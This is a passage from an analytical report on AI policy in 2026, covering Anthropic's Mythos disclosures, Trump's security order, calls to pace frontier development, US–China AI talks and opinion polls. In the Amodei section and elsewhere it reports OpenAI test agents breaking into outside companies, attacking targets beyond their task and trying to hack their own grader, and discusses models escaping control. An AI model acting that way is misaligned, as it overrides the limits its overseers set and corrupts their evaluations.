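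Opposition could also push construction abroad, which Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid. If local campaigns led companies to build in Middle Eastern dictatorships instead, the world might have as much computing power but less control over who could steal the models.

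## The AI security incidents of spring and summer 2026

From April to July 2026, much of the new pressure on governments came from what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about their own models. In the campaigns against companion chatbots and data centres, by contrast, campaigners chose which harms to publicise.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven large partners, such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more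 than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before similar models spread.

Less than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, the White House had published a plan for AI legislation that would largely leave companies alone so that they could outpace China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's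 heavy hand* (2026).

Mythos is the best explanation for the quick reversal, though one source told Axios that some of the work on testing had begun before it. It is less clear that publicity mattered. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials in private, and Bessent and Powell met the bankers so soon that they had probably heard about it before the public did. A confidential briefing might have produced a similar reaction.

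### A voluntary order and a compulsory shutdown

Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the administration was responding, according to E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. A draft executive order in May would have set up a 90-day government review of models before release. The White House pulled it over concerns that it would make the United States less competitive with China, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

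Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly instructs federal agencies. It gave them 30 days to start strengthening the government's computer defences and to form a clearinghouse in which companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. They had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

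The order gives companies no new duties and states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on those grounds, although Biden's order had named both dangers.

But the government could still use export controls, which the order did not limit, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

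In practice, officials took a frontier model off the market, which neither Biden's reporting rule nor SB 53 would have let them do. But they acted without published criteria, so no company could know in advance what would get a model suspended. Banning foreigners also makes more sense for keeping a secret or a lead than for preventing a loss of control of AI, which could happen just as easily with American users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that such controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money from repairing vulnerable systems.

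### The call for a way to pause

Two days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or even pause frontier AI development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Anthropic's AI, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark cautioned that this overstated the productivity gain.

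Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it, but it did not offer to stop alone. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark thought verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a developer that cheated could take the lead while others paused.

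Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more immediate regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws such as SB 53, but Amodei thought that Mythos had made the risks undeniable and that policymakers were now "unusually open" to action.

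### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training.

A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they did not propose a limit on capabilities, a deadline, or a rule for deciding when a slowdown should start. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken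 to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one contained a specific request, but addressed it to the government. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By a rough count based on LinkedIn figures, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They were not a random sample of employees, so their views cannot be assumed to match those of the many colleagues who did not sign.

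In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years. He also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Soares thought the statement was still "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that someone would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about it like that. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to slow down now.

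The break-in helped the statement get attention but probably did not prompt it. Employees of rival companies are unlikely to have agreed on a text and collected 1,224 signatures in seven days, and Anthropic had been making a similar case since early June. The lawmakers behind three states' frontier AI laws soon asked for more. In a letter released through the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called on the laboratories to set up an agreed framework for pacing immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

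### Demand for the dangerous model

The warnings about Mythos made organisations want to use it. Bessent and Powell urged the biggest banks to test it on their own systems, and five were reportedly doing so (The Next Web's *The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the NSA was using it too, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". European governments asked for access so they could run their own security tests. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

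Most of this demand did not come from the AI race. A bank that fears hackers would want a tool for finding flaws even if China had no AI industry. The NSA is an exception. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers at the agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. But the agency would have wanted such a model however it had learned of it.

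Rival developers also responded. In June OpenAI made its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI would have kept improving its models anyway, but Mythos may have made hacking ability more valuable.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said the model's abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he wanted democracies to deny chips to their adversaries. His testing proposals raise a reader's estimate of C, the harm from losing control in Roussel and colleagues' model, and his account of military power raises the estimate of W, the winner's advantage.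 A reader in Beijing who agreed with all of it could conclude that China must not fall behind.

The clearest new evidence that publicity speeds the AI race is the shorter review in Trump's order. If the reports about it are right, the government weakened a safety measure because it feared a rival. Without Mythos, though, there would probably have been no 90-day review to shorten.

### How Chinese analysts read the disclosures

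ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few Chinese commentators who doubted what Anthropic said about the model. Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC worried that Chinese companies were excluded. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to repair their systems, while Chinese companies had to find the same flaws by themselves, so the analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, Chinese officials feared that the Americans would use the model as a weapon, and resented being unable to get it.

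In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. His statement fits reports that Mythos led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. It is better evidence that American actions provoke Chinese reactions than most of the earlier American talk about AGI produced. But Z.ai was already trying to catch up, and what worried Chinese analysts was a hacking tool they could not use.

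Beijing also became more cautious. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Xi Jinping telling a Shanghai conference in July that AI must always remain "under human control". It also cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The same alarm can therefore support both safety rules and greater secrecy, and the secrecy would make a pause harder to verify.

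Anthropic's call for a pause was less persuasive in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before the call, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the call, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan researchers thought the figures that demonstrated the risk also showed investors how advanced the company was. They added that helping American spies with offensive hacking made Anthropic a poor leader for a global pause.

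Goldstein supported Anthropic's warning but noticed that its report never mentioned China, whose participation a global pause would require. He thought China's interest in safeguards was largely an attempt to blunt the American advantage. Neither he nor the Fudan researchers dismissed the danger, but they doubted the motives of whoever was proposing restraint, and more evidence about the danger will not remove that doubt. Both also pointed to the lack of a working verification system. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to help build something close to one.

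### Incidents compared with campaigns

The July break-in was harder to dismiss than an open letter because it had a victim. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. It was also a failure that no company would have planned as marketing. This may be why focus groups run by Engagious found a real incident more convincing than warnings from executives.

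Outsiders could check the flaws found by Mythos that developers had already patched, but Anthropic had picked the examples, and researchers could already find many such bugs without Mythos. Anthropic's June report on self-improvement relied mainly on the company's own data. Its critics included the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called it a "bait and switch" because tools that help human programmers are very different from AI that improves itself.

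Company disclosures also serve as advertising. Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", and a Chinese technology blogger observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was. Anthropic's warning could be sincere and still attract customers and investors. Campaign groups have no AI models to sell, but their warnings can also advertise the companies' products.

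Advocates can choose to talk about loss of control for years, but after an incident officials tend to concentrate on what has just happened, so a model that was good at hacking led to an order about hacking. In April Anthropic also controlled the timing, the examples and the list of partners. In July OpenAI had less control over the story but still held most of the evidence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said OpenAI should publish "far more details", according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

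Incidents can lead to quick action. Trump signed his order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, while Biden's came seven months after the pause letter. The urgency can also fade quickly. About six weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described as a major advance. But the European AI Office was still pursuing that summer's incidents in December, because the AI Act had already given it the power to demand answers.

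## The call to slow down and the US–China talks of autumn 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the government to prepare for a slowdown but stayed in their jobs. Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views by X's count, according to Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

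Coxon added that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives use milder words with the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

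### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

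Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, though he considered the pause proposed in 2023 premature.

His first step was for each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. They would examine the company's model training as well as its finished products, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

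In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

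Anthropic could take only the first step alone. That step lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises, which matters once companies have promised to go slower. The slowdown would begin only with the second step, which needed rival companies and probably the US government to agree.

Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China, stop smugglers, and keep Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). These restrictions would support the second step, because American companies could slow down and stay ahead if China couldn't get the chips to catch up. Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But the restrictions would make the third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with a country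 openly trying to hold it back. The next day, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position has the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone where they are. The objection applies mainly to the second step, since embedded evaluators would inspect Anthropic too.

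### How Trump and Beijing replied

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

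Trump replied to the call to slow down and the warnings of extinction, but not to Amodei's argument that the United States could slow down and keep its lead. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, he put C, the harm from losing control, close to zero and W, the winner's advantage, close to its maximum. His administration had already described AI as a race for global dominance in July 2025, so the essay did not give him these beliefs.

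Beijing replied to a different part of the essay, which China's commerce ministry called "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump rejected the essay's main proposal that same day.

The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI development and excluding China from global AI governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but was still trying to slow China down by restricting chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

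These critics attacked the chip request and the plan for democracies to act first, but they did not call the danger a hoax. Global Times even argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. So the passage meant to reassure Washington did not persuade Trump and gave Beijing its best reason to distrust the whole plan.

Another Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, explained why a company's essay could provoke a ministry. He said that once people describe AI as a technology that will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he is right, warnings from AI executives will always sound partly like statements by their governments, and this problem will get worse as the executives describe the stakes more seriously.

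In November, Amodei repeated his request in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), asking the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed a law that would set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, among other measures. He still thought stopping AI development would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

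### The agreement of 26 September

Diplomacy continued despite the commerce ministry's attack. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and on 26 September both governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

In that text, the two countries agree to set up a communication channel for "AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The American fact sheet has almost the same terms, but refers to "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese list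 contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

The American name for the dialogue makes it sound more ambitious than it is. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and three days later he ordered federal agencies to use it. So an American official can attend a dialogue on super intelligence without believing that AI far beyond human ability is possible.

The agreement requires each government to hold another exchange and help set up the channel. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government could hide an escaped model without breaking the agreement.

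Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would seem to rule out Amodei's third step if it involved an international inspector. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted a Chinese analyst who thought that regular working-level contacts could make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Such a channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from taking the break-in for an attack.

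### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump then turned to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

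The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Its use of outside evaluators resembles Amodei's first step, which Anthropic had begun to carry out by November, but the accord leaves out his second, the limit on speed.

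Companies can warn of AI's dangers and still attract investors. Basu cites reports from the same week that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, although Altman said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Expected profits can explain this investment without any fear of China, so it is not evidence of racing.

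On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Three weeks earlier, Trump had been calling the fear of AI a hoax. A task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but announcing one gives companies no new duties. Under an intelligence chief, it could focus on either dangerous models or Chinese competition.

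### Shenzhen, Paris and the United Nations

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations for the November talks by saying that the two countries would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

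Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in public, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed any global regulation of it. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

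Bessent gave the most specific reported result the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned the new agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switches the system on.

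Outside the US–China talks, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, The Next Web reported. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Trump rejected global rules on 19 November. Four days later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year.

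| Date | Result | Who took part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | One more exchange in November and a channel with no agreed trigger |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | US government | No new duties for companies |
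| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts, with no deadlines |
| 19 November | Shenzhen meeting | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account only |
| 23 November | Guterres's appeal | UN Secretary-General | Nothing |

None of these would let an official stop a training run or fine a company. The dialogue with China still matters because the governments most important to a treaty now discuss AI risks regularly. The Bletchley declaration had more than two dozen signatories, but it gave the US and China no way to call each other after an accident.

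### Five polls on the speed of AI

The public mood was clearer than the diplomacy. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026. Four of them date from the weeks after Amodei's essay:

| Poll | Sample and margin of error | What it asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats / Republicans / independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
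| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64 / 54 / 60 |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Should US companies stop, slow, keep the current pace of or speed up AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow) | 68 / 41 / 58 |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should US companies stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow) | Not published |
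| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 76 / 54 / counted with the party they lean towards |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82 / 59 / 74 |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same companies little more than a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about four points. It probably comes from the wording of the questions. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and included the option to stop or slow them "until their safety can be evaluated", so the delay had a purpose and an end. CBS asked about research and development in general and gave no reason for a slower pace.

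Someone who wants each powerful model to pass a safety check, but is otherwise happy with the speed of progress, could therefore consistently choose "slow down" for Quinnipiac and "current pace" for CBS. The results fit this explanation, because 37% chose the current pace in the CBS poll and only 14% did in Quinnipiac's. Amodei's proposal is closer to Quinnipiac's version, since he wanted time for evaluators to confirm that models were safe. Campaigners would be overclaiming if they cited the 77% as support for an open-ended slowdown, as would companies if they cited the 55% as evidence that barely half the country wants safety checks first.

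Opinion also seems to have become more partisan during the year. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 18 points higher among Democrats in the Economist poll in October than in the Fox poll in January, but only 5 points higher among Republicans. The gap between the parties grew from 10 points to 23. The comparison is rough because the two polls asked different questions and the samples of each party are small. But the change fits the politics of that autumn. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the Washington Post reported that Democrats were using his resistance to regulation to attack Republicans. Leicht had expected this to happen once AI became a major political issue.

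Even so, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls that gave results by party. The exception was the CBS poll, the only one of the four with a question about what companies should do. It is easier to agree that a technology is moving too fast than to say that American companies should slow down. None of the five polls measured how much people cared, and hardly anyone named AI as the most important issue in the November elections.

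### Had the governments already planned the talks?

The September warnings did not start the US–China talks on AI, which had been planned months earlier. The talks came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments had agreed to establish them. Bessent said that month that they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and could start within four to eight weeks. The two countries had a dialogue and a channel 18 days after Coxon resigned on 8 September.

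The talks started later than he expected. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Reuters cited five people familiar with the plans as saying that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit (AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026)). The talks were already being planned by then, so the break-in did not prompt them either, although it may have given the negotiators more to discuss.

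A proposal similar to the incident channel also predated Coxon's post. On 7 September Reuters reported that the United States wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. American officials had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where officials discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026)). Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

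AI was probably on the May agenda mainly because of Claude Mythos, which had alarmed Bessent in the spring, before he led the American side of the talks. Analysts told Reuters that Mythos was also among Beijing's priorities, along with how Washington would control the release of future models and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight ones. This is evidence that officials alarmed by what a model could do influenced the agenda. Voters and campaigners seem to have mattered much less. Biden and Xi had already held talks on AI, so the subject might have returned without Mythos, though perhaps not so soon.

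The September alarm could still have changed what the negotiators said or agreed. On 16 September, nine days after the White House denial, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Public worry may have made this easier to admit. But governments often deny meetings they have not yet announced, and in May Bessent had already described a shared interest in keeping models from non-state actors. In July the China analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The governments went further by agreeing on a channel, but they left "incident" undefined.

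The case that public alarm produced results is stronger inside the United States. Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September, but two weeks later he gathered the companies to sign an accord, and soon after that he announced his task force. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. With elections approaching and many Republicans uneasy about AI, he had a political reason to look active. But his administration was already discussing voluntary safety standards with the companies in July. The alarm probably affected the accord's timing and ceremony more than its contents, which committed the companies to little.

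The same caution applies to the evidence on the other side. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Amodei had asked for tighter controls two months earlier, but so had many others, and Washington had been restricting chips since 2022. In July it was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. The new curbs suggest that this restraint was weakening by November, even as the two governments agreed on guardrails for AI.

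## What the attention of 2023–2026 gained and what it sped up

The autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China produced mostly promises, and it is hard to show that the September warnings caused either the promises or the new chip restrictions. The earlier cases raise similar doubts. The table's last column rates the evidence that attention caused the results.

| Source of attention | Main audience | Governance gain | Does it bind companies, and does it still stand? | Added racing | Evidence that attention was the cause |
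|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letters, soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Public and governments | Biden's reporting rule, Bletchley declaration, safety institutes | The reporting rule did until January 2025. The rest never did | None traced to the letters | Fair for what governments discussed, weak for whether they acted |
| *Situational Awareness* | Officials, investors, AI developers | None found | – | Perhaps the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, which was only advice | Weak |
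| US and Chinese leaders' statements and programmes | Each other | 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons | No | Chip controls and retaliation | Good for chips, weak for AGI |
| Fights over US state laws and preemption | Legislators and voters | SB 53, RAISE Act, defeat of the moratorium | Yes. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | None clear, though opponents cited China | Strong for the moratorium's defeat, fair for SB 53 |
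| Experts working on the EU code and in safety institutes | Officials and companies | Detailed EU rules, government testing | The AI Act does. The institutes need companies' consent | None from the code | Fair for the experts' influence on the text |
| Families' lawsuits over chatbots | Voters and legislators | SB 243 | Yes, but only for finished products | None found | Good for SB 243, none for frontier rules |
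| Mythos and the July break-in | Officials, banks, then the public | Trump's June order, EU inquiries | The order does not. The EU's powers predate the incidents | A weaker review of models, Chinese efforts to match Mythos | Strong for the order, fair for the weaker review |
| September 2026 calls to slow down | Public, Trump, Beijing | US–China dialogue, White House accord | No | Perhaps tighter chip curbs | Weak for the dialogue, fair for the accord's timing |

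### Where the binding rules came from

Legislators and experts spent months or years on the rules that now bind frontier developers: the AI Act and its code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Public attention helped put their subjects on the agenda, but small groups wrote the texts outside the peaks of public alarm, when fewer people were watching.

The peaks of alarm brought faster but weaker results. Biden's order lasted only until Trump revoked it, and Trump's own order gave companies no new duties. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and is voluntary. Presidents can act quickly because they don't need anyone else to agree, which also makes it easy for the next president to undo what they did.

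This comparison is a little unfair to 2026. California took 19 months to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, so a law prompted by the September warnings was unlikely to pass by December.

The clearest signs of racing came from officials and executives who were talking to each other. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project named China as its reason, and the White House reportedly gave the same reason when it pulled the 90-day review. No case shows alarmed voters pushing a government into a crash programme. But these cases can't establish that publicity is safe when aimed at voters and dangerous when aimed at officials, because the two groups heard different messages. Aschenbrenner told officials that superintelligence would decide wars, while the families who sued chatbot companies described what had happened to their children. Nobody has run a large campaign that told voters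 about military dominance.

### Customers, products and investment

Spending on AI has grown rapidly since 2023. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the 2024 total.

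Much of this growth is due to paying customers. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Companies can spend this money on more computing power, which gives them better models to sell.

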